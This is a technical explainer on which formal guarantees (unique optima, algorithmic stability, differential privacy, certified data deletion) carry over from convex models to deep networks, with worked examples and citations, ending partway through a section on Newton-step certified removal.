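# Which formal guarantees survive the move from convex models to deep networks

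## What a unique global optimum is, and why deep networks lack one

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training chooses those numbers so that the function fits a set of examples. Researchers mostly judge the result by experiment, but they can prove theorems about a few properties, such as that a deleted record has left no usable trace in the model or that no small change to an input will flip a prediction. Many of these theorems were first proved for well-behaved convex problems, where the training error, plotted over all possible parameter settings, forms a single bowl. The proofs rely on the bottom of that bowl, which is the one best setting that every training run approaches. Deep neural networks, the many-layered models used in almost all current AI systems, have no such bowl. Whether a theorem still holds for them depends on where its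 proof used the bottom, and identifying that step requires some terms from optimisation.

### Training as minimisation

Write w for the list of all the parameters and z₁, …, zₙ for the training examples. A loss ℓ(w; z) is a number that grows as the model's prediction on example z gets worse. Training looks for a w that makes the average loss small:

F(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(w; zᵢ)

Practitioners often add a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the ordinary length of the vector w. This penalty discourages large parameters and is called L2 regularisation or, a little loosely, weight decay.

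| Term | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ∇F(w) | (∂F/∂w₁, …, ∂F/∂w_d) | the direction in which F rises fastest, and how fast |
| Hessian ∇²F(w) | the matrix with entries ∂²F/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ | the curvature of F at w |
| Global minimum w* | F(w*) ≤ F(w) for every w | no setting anywhere does better |
| Local minimum w* | F(w*) ≤ F(w) for every w within some distance r > 0 | no nearby setting does better |
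| Convexity | F(θu + (1−θ)v) ≤ θF(u) + (1−θ)F(v), for 0 ≤ θ ≤ 1 | a straight chord between two points of the surface never dips below it |
| Strong convexity (λ > 0) | F(v) ≥ F(u) + ∇F(u)ᵀ(v−u) + (λ/2)‖v−u‖² | F curves upward by at least λ in every direction, everywhere |
| Lipschitz constant L | ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L‖u−v‖ | f changes by at most L per unit of movement; for a loss, L bounds the gradient |
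| Smoothness β | ‖∇F(u) − ∇F(v)‖ ≤ β‖u−v‖ | the gradient changes by at most β per unit of movement |

The eigenvalues of the Hessian give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. A twice-differentiable F is convex when no eigenvalue is negative at any w, and λ-strongly convex when every eigenvalue is at least λ at every w. The gradient is zero at every minimum and also at saddle points, where the surface curves up in some directions and down in others.

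A strongly convex function F has only one minimizer. The gradient is zero at a minimizer w*, so setting u = w* in the strong convexity inequality gives F(v) ≥ F(w*) + (λ/2)‖v−w*‖², which means F is strictly higher at every other point. The same quadratic growth guarantees that a minimum exists, because F increases without limit in all directions and its low values must therefore lie in a bounded region. Strict convexity, a weaker condition that requires chords to lie strictly above the surface, guarantees only uniqueness. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) proves this by showing that if two different points shared the lowest value, their midpoint would be lower still.

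Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no prediction, shows where the strong convexity comes from in practice. It turns a feature vector x into a probability σ(wᵀx), with σ(t) = 1/(1+e⁻ᵗ). With labels yᵢ = ±1 and an L2 penalty, training minimises

F(w) = (1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢwᵀxᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Differentiating twice, and writing pᵢ for σ(wᵀxᵢ), gives the curvature in any direction v:

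vᵀ∇²F(w)v = (1/n) Σ pᵢ(1−pᵢ)(vᵀxᵢ)² + λ‖v‖² ≥ λ‖v‖²

The sum over the data is never negative and the penalty adds λ, so the curvature is at least λ for any dataset. F is therefore λ-strongly convex and has exactly one minimiser.

Without the penalty, convexity guarantees neither that a minimum exists nor that it is unique. With a single example, x = 1 and y = 1, the loss is log(1+e⁻ʷ), which is strictly convex but has no minimum, because it approaches zero as w grows and never reaches it. If two columns of the data are identical, the loss depends only on the sum of their two weights, so any minimum belongs to a whole line of minima.

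When every feature vector has length at most R, the data part of each loss has Lipschitz constant R and smoothness constant R²/4. The penalty's gradient, λw, grows with w, so the full objective, like every strongly convex function, has no Lipschitz constant over the whole space. Several proofs need both strong convexity and a Lipschitz constant, so they either confine w to a ball or apply the constant only to the data part.

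### Existence, uniqueness and arrival

Speaking of "the optimum" implies that a minimum exists, that there is only one, and that training ends there. Strong convexity guarantees the first two, and it lets training get as close to the minimum as desired. Gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, repeats the step w ← w − η∇F(w) with a small step size η. On a smooth convex function, its excess loss over the minimum shrinks like 1/T after T steps. On a smooth and strongly convex function, the excess loss shrinks by a constant factor at every step, as *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (2023) sets out.

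Even then a real run never quite arrives. Tan, Gascón and colleagues, in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, give two reasons: algorithms stop once the model is good enough, and a computer's finite-precision numbers may be unable to represent the exact minimiser. Strong convexity makes the shortfall measurable, since

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖/λ

With λ = 0.1 and a gradient of length 0.001, the model lies within 0.01 of the unique minimiser. Calculating this bound doesn't require knowing where the minimiser is.

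In networks each claim can fail separately. The least familiar failure is that of existence, which can occur even in a very small network. Consider a network with one hidden unit and an S-shaped activation σ, whose output is v·σ(wx + b) + c, fitted to three successive inputs with targets 0, 1 and 0. As x grows, this output either only rises or only falls, so it cannot match the peak in the middle. The best fit under that restriction is a step, with 0 at the first input and ½ at the other two, which gives an average squared error of 1/6. But the network's output cannot be equal at two different inputs unless it is constant, and a constant has a larger error. The error can therefore approach 1/6 as w grows without limit, but no finite setting attains it. *Blow up phenomena for gradient descent optimization methods* (2022) contains the proof for three data points of this kind.

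Larger networks can also lack a global optimum. In *SAD Neural Networks*, Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025) studied fully connected networks with smooth activations such as the logistic function, the hyperbolic tangent and GELU, which is used in the language models BERT and GPT-3. They showed that when the target is a polynomial of degree two or more, and the network and dataset are large enough, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it. For example, if the target is x² and the activation σ has nonzero curvature at c, the combination (σ(c+hx) − 2σ(c) + σ(c−hx))/h² approximates a multiple of x² increasingly well as h shrinks, but its output weights, of order 1/h², grow without bound. They also proved that gradient flow, an idealised training process with infinitely small steps, sends the parameters to infinity once the loss is low enough. In their experiments with ordinary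 optimisers, including one on handwritten digits, the parameters also kept growing as the loss fell.

Their divergence theorem covers gradient flow but not the noisy, finite steps of real training. It also fails for networks built on ReLU, the activation max(0, t), which do have global minima for these targets. With an L2 penalty, a global minimum exists for every network they consider. General convergence theorems tend to avoid the problem by assuming that the parameters stay bounded, and *Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* (2023) describes proving or disproving that assumption as an open problem in most training scenarios.

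### A curve of minimisers

Since a penalty repairs existence, one might hope that it repairs uniqueness too. It does not, and a model with two parameters is enough to show why. Take a network with one unit per layer and no activation, so that its prediction is abx, and train it on the single example x = 1, y = 1 with half the squared error:

F(a, b) = (ab − 1)²/2

The loss is zero wherever ab = 1, which is a hyperbola with one branch through (1, 1) and another through (−1, −1). Every point on it makes the same prediction for every input. The loss is not convex, because the midpoint between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) is the origin, where the loss is ½. The Hessian has diagonal entries b² and a² and off-diagonal entry 2ab − 1. At (1, 1) all its entries are 1 and its eigenvalues are 0 and 2. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve, where the loss is flat, and it makes the Hessian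 non-invertible. At (10, 0.1), the eigenvalues are 0 and 100.01. Two parameter settings that give the same function can therefore have very different curvature, which affects any method that uses the Hessian.

The endpoint of a run depends on its starting point. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so a run from (½, ½) ends at (1, 1), while a run from (2, 0) ends near (2.06, 0.49).

Now add the penalty (λ/2)(a² + b²) with 0 < λ < 1. Setting the gradient to zero leaves the origin, which is a saddle point, and two minimisers:

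a = b = ±√(1 − λ)

The penalty reduces each branch of the curve to a single point. For λ = 0.1, the two points are about (0.95, 0.95) and (−0.95, −0.95). Both give the prediction 0.9x, and the Hessian at each has eigenvalues 0.2 and 1.8. The penalised loss is therefore strictly convex near each minimiser, but the minimiser is not unique. It becomes unique only when λ ≥ 1, and it is then the origin, where the model predicts zero for every input.

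In logistic regression, the unpenalised curvature was never negative, so adding λ made it positive. The network's unpenalised Hessian at (t, t) has an eigenvalue 1 − t², which becomes arbitrarily negative as t grows, so no fixed λ can make the curvature positive everywhere. Weight decay leaves a network with several optima unless the network is rewritten as a different, convex problem, which works for some architectures.

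The flat curve is the simplest example of a general fact about networks: their parameters can change without changing the function they compute. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey of such transformations, explains that in a two-layer linear network with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, any invertible matrix g turns one minimiser into another, (W₂g⁻¹, gW₁). ReLU networks allow a narrower version, in which multiplying the weights into a hidden unit by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Attention, which lets a transformer relate the words of a text to each other, again allows any invertible matrix, because its query and key matrices affect the output only through their product. For a head of dimension 64, that alone gives 64² = 4,096 independent directions in which the parameters can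 move without changing the function.

Reordering hidden units also produces copies of a global minimum, which need not be connected by a path of constant loss. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their weights, changes the parameter vector but not the function the network computes. A layer of m distinct units has m! such arrangements, which for m = 10 is 3,628,800. In a network with d − 1 hidden layers of n units each, every global minimum has (n!)^(d−1) − 1 equivalent partners, according to *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019). An L2 penalty does not distinguish between them, since reordering leaves ‖w‖ unchanged. In networks wider than the task requires, the separate copies merge into connected families of global minima, according to *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021).

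### Where training actually ends

Training a deep network can fail to reach a global optimum because it heads toward a worse local minimum. *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2018) proves that such minima can exist "at infinity", where hidden units saturate, the network outputs the average target for every input, and the loss levels off above its best value. Many runs also stop early. For example, developers of large language models usually end training when the planned computation is spent, while the loss is still falling.

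In general, a small gradient also does not guarantee that a network's parameters are close to a minimiser. At the point (0.001, 0.001) of the two-parameter model, the gradient has length about 0.0014, small enough to suggest convergence, but the nearest minimiser is about 1.4 away.

A training loss near zero does not determine the model either. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and varied only the size of the random starting weights. With plain stochastic gradient descent (gradient steps computed on small random batches) at a low learning rate, every setting fitted more than 99.5% of the training images. Accuracy on new images fell from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest, and training for 5,000 epochs, or passes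 through the data, left the gap essentially unchanged. They chose this setup as a diagnostic. A well-tuned recipe with momentum, weight decay and augmented data reached 94.2% and removed the gap, so good practice can eliminate this particular dependence on the starting weights.

If the many minimisers were all reorderings and rescalings of one function, one could restore uniqueness by choosing a representative from each family of copies. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10, copied it at the start or partway through training, changed one copy slightly, and finished both runs with identical data order and random choices. When they changed even a single weight at the start, the training loss rose to a barrier on the straight line between the two final parameter vectors, so the two did not lie in one convex basin. Changes made after only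 0.5% of training had much less effect. Reordering the hidden units of one network to match the other as closely as possible did not shrink the barriers. Kwok and colleagues concede that a better matching algorithm might still find a correspondence, but they think it unlikely. The networks' internal representations also differed.

The random seed strongly affects which mistakes a trained network makes, but hardly affects how many. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) compares this with the convex case. On CIFAR-10, repeated training of a regularised linear model gave test accuracies with a standard deviation below 0.01%. For a small network, 60,000 runs that differed only in the seed had a standard deviation of about 0.15%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart. Most of that variation comes from which images happened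 to be in the test set, and Jordan estimates the spread in true accuracy at 0.033%. Yet one test image was classified correctly in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. A guarantee about one person's record or one particular input therefore concerns predictions that can change from one run to the next.

Language models show the same unevenness. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Between seeds, the smallest models' predictions differed about as much at the end of training as at the start, while larger models' predictions diverged early and then slowly converged again. Predictions agreed least on rare words. These models are tiny by present standards. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical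 Prior* (2026), a language model's average benchmark score varied by only half a point across three seeds. In contrast, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing the seed when fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model mattered more than any change of data or recipe. Across three seeds, the model never produced the requested answer line on between 3% and 41% of questions, but the language of its reasoning did not change.

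The number of good solutions also does not predict how much they disagree. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. Varying the starting weights often produced fewer near-optimal models, but more disagreement among them, than varying the order of the data.

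The sharpest example is a formal guarantee that itself varies with the training seed. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten digit classifiers with different seeds and used a verification program to try to prove, for each input, that no small disturbance changes the answer. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057%, while the share of inputs with a proof had a standard deviation of 28.9% around a mean of 54.3%. Ten networks and 100 inputs make a small sample, but the gap between the two standard deviations is far too large for sampling error to explain.

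### Comparing distributions

If the same data can yield many models, then training on those data defines a probability distribution over models, and each training run draws one sample from it. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue for treating the outcome of training as this distribution. We can then measure the effect of one record by comparing the distribution of models trained with it to the distribution of models trained without it.

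The usual yardstick is (ε, δ)-indistinguishability. Two distributions P and Q satisfy it when, for every event S,

P(S) ≤ e^ε·Q(S) + δ and Q(S) ≤ e^ε·P(S) + δ

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the probability of any event when a record is in the training data is at most e^ε times its probability without the record, plus δ, and the same holds in reverse. Suppose training can produce only three models, A, B and C. Their probabilities are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 with the record, and 0.40, 0.60 and 0 without it. Model A is 1.25 times as likely with the record, and B is about 1.22 times as likely without it, so e^ε = 1.25, or ε ≈ 0.223, covers both. Model C appears only when the record is present, and no multiple of zero reaches 0.01, so δ must be at least 0.01. With δ = 0.01, the bound also holds for combined events: "A or C" has probability 0.51 with the record, which is exactly 1.25 × 0.40 +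 0.01. Seeing model A reveals little about whether the record was present, but seeing C proves that it was, and δ limits how often this happens.

The definition requires randomness but not convexity. If training is deterministic and the record changes the result even in the tenth decimal place, the event "the output is exactly this model" has probability 1 in one case and 0 in the other. Only δ = 1 then satisfies the definition, which guarantees nothing. The standard remedy is to add noise in proportion to the result's sensitivity, the furthest it can move when one example changes. A unique minimiser makes sensitivity easy to bound.

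Five kinds of guarantee draw on these ideas. A deletion certificate states that a model with a record removed is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from one retrained without that record. An influence function uses the gradient and the Hessian at the trained parameters to estimate how leaving out a training example would have changed the model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that its textbook derivation assumes there is a single minimum and that training has found it. A robustness certificate proves that a prediction stays the same under any change of a stated size to the input or the training data. Differential privacy bounds, in terms of ε and δ, how far any one person's record can shift the distribution of trained models. A proof of training lets a developer convince an outsider, often without revealing the data, that a model was produced from the declared data by the declared procedure, or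 that it is close to the optimum for those data.

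## How far a trained model moves when one training example changes

Deletion certificates, differential privacy and some proofs of training rely on the distance between two models whose training data differ in one example. For a strongly convex loss, this distance has an upper bound that shrinks as the dataset grows.

### The distance between two minimisers

Let F be the average loss on the examples z₁, …, zₙ. Suppose that F is λ-strongly convex with minimiser w*, and let w be any other point. Write down the strong convexity inequality from w to w*, then from w* to w, and add the two. The loss values cancel, which leaves

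(∇F(w) − ∇F(w*))ᵀ(w − w*) ≥ λ‖w − w*‖²

The gradient at w* is zero, and the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. So ‖∇F(w)‖·‖w − w*‖ ≥ λ‖w − w*‖², and dividing by the distance gives the gradient-to-distance bound from the previous section:

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖/λ

Now replace one example zₖ with z′, and call the new average loss F′ and its minimiser w′*. The old gradients summed to zero at w*, so only the replacement contributes to the new gradient there:

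∇F′(w*) = (1/n)(∇ℓ(w*; z′) − ∇ℓ(w*; zₖ))

If each example's loss has Lipschitz constant L, this vector has length at most 2L/n. F′ is also λ-strongly convex, so the gradient-to-distance bound applies to it at the point w*:

‖w* − w′*‖ ≤ 2L/(λn)

With L = 1, λ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the minimiser moves by at most 0.02. An L2 penalty adds the same term to F and F′, so it cancels in F − F′ and L depends only on the data part of the loss.

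No general argument can improve on this bound, because the one-parameter losses zᵢw + λw²/2, with each zᵢ between −L and L, attain it. The minimiser is the mean of the zᵢ divided by −λ, so changing one zᵢ from −L to L shifts it by exactly 2L/(λn). If an example is removed and the others keep their weight of 1/n, the minimiser moves at most half as far. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) proved this removal bound in *Stability and Generalization* for a broad family of regularised methods, including support vector machines.

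If two runs each stop short of their minimisers, with a gradient of length at most g, their final models are at most 2L/(λn) + 2g/λ apart. Stopping early adds no more to this bound than the changed example does if g is at most L/n, which is 0.0001 in the example above. The method for convex losses in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) accepts a model once its gradient length falls below a threshold of this order, then adds Gaussian noise.

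### Two training runs, step by step

A second way to bound the distance, used by Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) in *Train faster, generalize better*, is to start two runs from the same point, one on each dataset, and track how far apart they drift. This approach does not use the minimiser.

Suppose the runs are at u and v and both take a gradient step of size η on the same loss. Their gradients differ by H(u − v), where H is the average of the Hessian along the segment from v to u. After the step, the runs differ by (I − ηH)(u − v), where I is the identity matrix. Along an eigenvector of H with curvature h, the difference shrinks or grows by the factor 1 − ηh. For a β-smooth loss and a step size of at most 1/β, the range of possible curvatures determines the largest factor.

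The replaced example adds to the drift. Stochastic gradient descent on single examples picks it with probability 1/n, and the two gradients then differ by up to a further 2L. Full gradient descent includes it at every step, but with weight 1/n. In both cases the distance d (its average, for stochastic gradient descent) satisfies

dₜ₊₁ ≤ ρdₜ + 2ηL/n

where ρ is the factor for one step. Solving this recursion from d₀ = 0 gives the last column of the table, and the fourth column shows ρ¹⁰⁰ for η = 0.01, β = 10 and, in the first row, λ = 1.

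| Loss | Curvature | Factor ρ per step | Over 100 steps | Distance after T steps, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ-strongly convex | λ to β | 1 − ηλ | 0.37 | 2L/(λn), for every T |
| Convex | 0 to β | 1 | 1 | 2ηLT/n |
| Neither | −β to β | 1 + ηβ | 13,800 | (2L/(βn))·((1 + ηβ)ᵀ − 1), with T as an exponent |

Under strong convexity, each step shrinks the drift from earlier steps, and the total never exceeds the bound for the minimisers. With convexity alone the drift can add up, and without convexity it can compound. With L = 1 and n = 10,000, the convex bound after 100 steps is 0.0002 and the non-convex one is 0.28. Each step moves a run by at most ηL = 0.01, so after 200 steps two runs from the same start are at most 4 apart, whatever their data. The non-convex bound at that point is about 3,800, far looser than this trivial limit.

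The factor of 1 for convex losses also depends on smoothness. *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (2020) proves that runs on convex losses with kinks can separate by much more than 2ηLT/n.

Weight decay of strength λ changes the non-convex factor to 1 + η(β − λ), as Hardt and colleagues show, so it guarantees contraction only when λ exceeds β. In the two-parameter network of the previous section, a penalty strong enough to force a unique minimiser also forced every prediction to zero. Gradient clipping enforces the gradient bound L, but it doesn't change the curvature that causes the compounding.

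### From a distance to indistinguishability

A distance bound determines how much noise is enough to hide the changed example. If two models u and v are at most Δ apart, and independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ goes into every parameter of each, then for ε ≤ 1 the results are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable when

σ = (Δ/ε)·√(2 ln(1.25/δ))

For Δ = 0.02, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the required noise is about 0.097 per coordinate.

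Suppose a noisy output x came from u. The logarithm of the ratio of its probability density under u to that under v is (‖x − v‖² − ‖x − u‖²)/(2σ²). When u and v are the full distance Δ apart, this equals Δ²/(2σ²) + (Δ/σ)g, where g is standard normal. Here Δ/σ is about 0.206, so the logarithm exceeds ε = 1 only when g is above 4.74. The probability of that is about one in a million, well below δ.

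Every coordinate receives noise, so the whole noise vector is much longer than σ. Its length is about σ√d for d parameters, which is about 1 for a model with 100 parameters and about 97 for one with a million. The distance that the noise must mask is 0.02 in both cases.

The formula also requires a distance bound that always holds, but the recursion for stochastic gradient descent bounds only an average. Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Descend or Rewind?*, address this with Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its mean. If the root-mean-square distance is at most Δ, the noise must grow by a factor of 1/√δ, about 316 for δ = 10⁻⁵, and the slack doubles to 2δ. The factor rises to 1/δ, or 100,000, if only the mean distance is known to be at most Δ. The required noise can therefore be too large for the model to remain useful, even when the average distance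 is small.

### A loss with two minima

Both routes fail once the loss has two competing minima, and one parameter is enough to show how. Let n be an odd number of at least 3, let each example be a number z equal to −1 or 1, and let its loss be (w² − 1)²/4 + zw. The average loss is then

f(w) = (w² − 1)²/4 + tw

where t is the mean of the examples. If the −1s outnumber the 1s by one, t is −1/n, and changing a single −1 into a 1 makes it 1/n.

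Without the tilt tw, the loss has two equally deep minima, at −1 and 1. When t = −1/n, the minimum near 1 is slightly deeper, and when t = 1/n, the minimum near −1 is. So changing one example moves the global minimiser by slightly more than 2, however many examples there are.

The local minimum near 1, by contrast, moves a distance of about 1/n. Setting the derivative w³ − w + t to zero gives w ≈ 1 − t/2 there, so the minimum moves from about 1 + 1/(2n) to about 1 − 1/(2n). The convex formula 2L/(λn) gives the same distance with local values, since the curvature λ near 1 is about 2 and the data term zw has Lipschitz constant L = 1. The proof still works because it needs strong convexity only on the segment between the old and new minimisers, and the function is strongly convex on that segment near 1.

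So a claim about the global minimiser fails here at every sample size, but a claim about the minimum a run reaches can hold if both runs enter the same bowl, which depends on where they start. From w = 0.5, gradient flow ends near 1 on either dataset. From w = 0, where the slope is t, the two runs move in opposite directions. The ridge between the bowls lies near w = t, so the runs end in different bowls only if they start between about −1/n and 1/n.

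If the starting point is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the probability of ending near 1 is about (1 + 1/n)/2 on the first dataset and (1 − 1/n)/2 on the second, a ratio of about 1 + 2/n. A little noise then hides the shift of 1/n within each bowl, so the two distributions over models are almost indistinguishable even though the global minimiser has jumped. The proof requires knowing where the ridge between the bowls is, and nobody knows this for a deep network.

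A small network can show the same split. Charles and Papailiopoulos (2017), in *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima*, study the model (wx)² + wx, trained with squared error on a dataset almost exactly balanced between two kinds of example. Near w ≈ 0.598 the gradients from the two kinds cancel, so one further example determines the sign of the average gradient. For every n, there is a range of starting points from which changing that example makes full gradient descent end in a different basin, and the loss on some test input then differs by at least ½. For stochastic gradient descent with a step size of 1, the expected difference in loss is of order 1/n, because the first step almost always uses an example that the datasets share and moves both runs away from this point in the same direction.

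### Algorithmic stability

Learning theorists usually measure the effect of an example by the loss and not by the parameters. An algorithm A has uniform stability s if, for all datasets S and S′ that differ in one example and for every possible example z,

E|ℓ(A(S); z) − ℓ(A(S′); z)| ≤ s

where the average runs over the algorithm's random choices. Multiplying a distance bound by L gives such an s, so exact minimisation of a strongly convex loss has s ≤ 2L²/(λn).

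Stability also limits overfitting. The expected gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data is at most s, because exchanging a training example for a fresh one changes the loss on it by at most s on average. For losses between 0 and M, Bousquet and Elisseeff also bound the gap in an individual training run. With probability at least 1 − p it is at most

2s + (4ns + M)·√(ln(1/p)/(2n))

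where s now refers to removing an example, so that s ≤ L²/(λn). Take L = M = 1, n = 10,000 and p = 0.05. With λ = 1 the bound is about 0.06. With λ = 0.01 it is about 4.9, which is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1. A later bound by Feldman and Vondrák, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents, reduces this dependence on s from a factor of order √n to logarithmic factors.

Bousquet and Elisseeff warn that an algorithm which simply minimises training error is not stable in this sense. A stable algorithm has to accept a significant number of training errors to get a simpler function. The image classifiers in the previous section made very few, fitting more than 99.5% of their training images.

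### Bounds for non-convex training

Hardt and colleagues found a way to apply stability to networks by analysing the algorithm and not its optimum. Their non-convex theorem assumes a smooth, Lipschitz loss between 0 and 1 and step sizes of at most c/t at step t. It gives, up to constants,

s ≲ T^(βc/(βc+1))/n

Because the steps shrink, the product of the factors 1 + βc/t over T steps grows only like T^(βc), not exponentially. The proof also uses what Hardt, Recht and Singer call a burn-in period. The two runs are identical until stochastic gradient descent first draws the changed example, and the chance of drawing it within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n. By the time it appears, the steps have usually become small. Full gradient descent has no such period, and they could not prove any reasonable stability for it without convexity.

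With β = 10, c = 0.1, L = 1 and n = 10,000, the full theorem gives s ≤ 0.028 after 100,000 steps, or ten passes through the data. This bound is of limited use because the step sizes total only about 1.2, as much as 121 steps at a constant size of 0.01. Charles and Papailiopoulos point out that provably converging to a point with a small gradient may take exponentially many steps this small. Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and found that training converged faster, and to better accuracy, with steps shrinking like 1/√t than with steps shrinking like 1/t.

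Better analysis alone cannot remove the problem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, constructed losses that match the convex and strongly convex bounds up to constant factors. For non-convex losses with steps a/(βt), they improved the upper bound from T^(a/(1+a))/n to T^a/n^(1+a), up to a logarithmic factor, and found a loss that attains it. With constant steps, they gave a smooth non-convex loss whose stability is at least exp(aT/2)/n², for some positive constant a. They build such losses from quadratics that curve downwards in some direction, where each step actually multiplies the distance between two runs by a constant factor. Any useful bound for constant steps therefore needs a further assumption about the loss or the data.

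Uniform stability can fail when the loss has several basins, even if it is strongly convex within each one. *Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Localized ε-Covers* (2022) gives an example in which the uniform-stability bound stays above a constant for every number of training examples n. A long enough run almost certainly draws the changed example, and a single step on it moves the run permanently into another basin. A different technique still gives a generalisation bound that goes to zero as n grows, so the failure of the stability argument does not mean the model overfits.

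Ma and colleagues add the assumption that multiplying all of a network's weights by a positive factor c multiplies its output by c^H. Rescaling the weights then leaves the network's classifications unchanged, so they track only the direction of the weight vector. For H = 3, actual steps of order 1/√t can then correspond to steps of order 1/t in the direction, which are small enough for the stability proof. The proof also requires a special loss function and a training loss that stays above half of the best loss achievable on the noisy-label distribution. A network that memorises its noisy labels violates the condition on the training loss.

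The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition is an assumption about the shape of the loss. It requires

½‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ μ(F(w) − F*)

where F* is the lowest value of F and μ is positive. Every point with zero gradient is then a global minimum, but there may be many of them. The two-parameter loss (ab − 1)²/2 satisfies the condition with μ = a² + b² at each point, so it does so comfortably near its curve of minimisers and fails only close to the saddle at the origin. Charles and Papailiopoulos prove that an algorithm which reaches a global minimum of such a loss is stable on average: removing an example changes the expected loss on that same example by at most 2L²/(μ(n − 1)).

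For uniform stability, which covers the worst dataset and the worst test example, they also have to assume that the minimiser reached on one dataset is the closest one to the minimiser reached on the other. This always holds when the minimiser is unique, but they call the assumption "extremely strict" and say that it generally fails when there are infinitely many minima. The worst-case guarantee therefore requires most of what the PL condition was meant to replace.

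Another group of results measures stability by the change in an algorithm's gradients instead of its losses. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) describes work by Lei that takes this approach. If changing one example alters the gradients by at most ε, the average gradients on the training data and on the whole population differ by a term of order ε + 1/√n. A model with a small training gradient then also has a small gradient on new data, but it could still have moved far or into a different bowl of the loss surface.

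### What happens in real networks

To measure the drift directly, Hardt and colleagues also trained pairs of networks with the same random seed on datasets that differed in one example, and recorded the distance between their parameters during training. The distance grew more slowly than linearly, even where their theory allowed exponential growth. For an ImageNet classifier, the two networks ended further apart when the changed example came at the start of each pass through the data than when it came at the end.

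Kwok and colleagues perturbed the weights rather than the data and also found no exponential growth in distance. But their early perturbations still sent runs into different basins, so slow growth in distance doesn't guarantee that two runs end up in the same one. Neither experiment can provide the Δ needed to set the scale of Gaussian noise, because a formal guarantee must hold for the worst pair of datasets, which may not be among the pairs tested.

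In the same experiments, pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable during fine-tuning than randomly initialised ones. This makes it more plausible that arguments confined to a single bowl-shaped region of the loss apply to fine-tuning. But for BERT language models on two language-understanding tasks, the checkpoint with the most pre-training was the least stable of the three tested.

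## Certificates that data has been deleted from a convex model

A model trained on a person's record is still influenced by it after the record is deleted from the database. Retraining without the record removes that influence, but retraining for every deletion request takes a lot of computation. Certified deletion instead uses a faster update, with a proof that the updated model is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from a retrained one. For strongly convex losses, the proof uses the bounds on how far the minimiser moves when a record is removed.

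### Indistinguishable from retraining

Let A be a randomized training algorithm, D a dataset and z one of its records. A deletion method M takes the trained model, the data and z, and returns a new model. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) say that M performs (ε, δ)-certified removal if, for every D and z, the updated model M(A(D), D, z) is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from A(D∖z), where D∖z is the dataset without z. Retraining without z meets this definition with ε = δ = 0. Differentially private training meets it with no update, because it already limits each record's influence on the model, but it usually reduces accuracy substantially.

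Without added noise, even a tiny difference between the updated model and one retrained without the deleted record can reveal that record. In an example from Guo and colleagues, only the deleted record has a non-zero value for some feature. Retraining with an L2 penalty sets that feature's weight to exactly zero, so any weight left on it reveals that the record was in the training data.

The certificate is a theorem about the deletion method. Showing that a company actually ran the method requires a different kind of proof.

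### One Newton step

The method of Guo and colleagues applies to linear models such as L2-regularised logistic regression. They minimise the sum of the losses instead of the average:

J(w) = Σ ℓ(w; zᵢ) + (λn/2)‖w‖²

Let w* be the minimiser, and let J′ be the same sum without the last record zₙ and its share of the penalty. Write g = ∇ℓ(w*; zₙ) + λw* for the deleted record's part of the gradient, and H for the Hessian of J′ at w*. The update is

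w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹g

This is one step of Newton's method, which replaces a function by the quadratic with the same gradient and curvature and moves to the minimum of that quadratic. In least-squares regression J′ is itself quadratic, so the step reaches the new minimiser exactly and deletion needs no noise. For other losses, the gradient of J′ at w⁻ is small but not zero.

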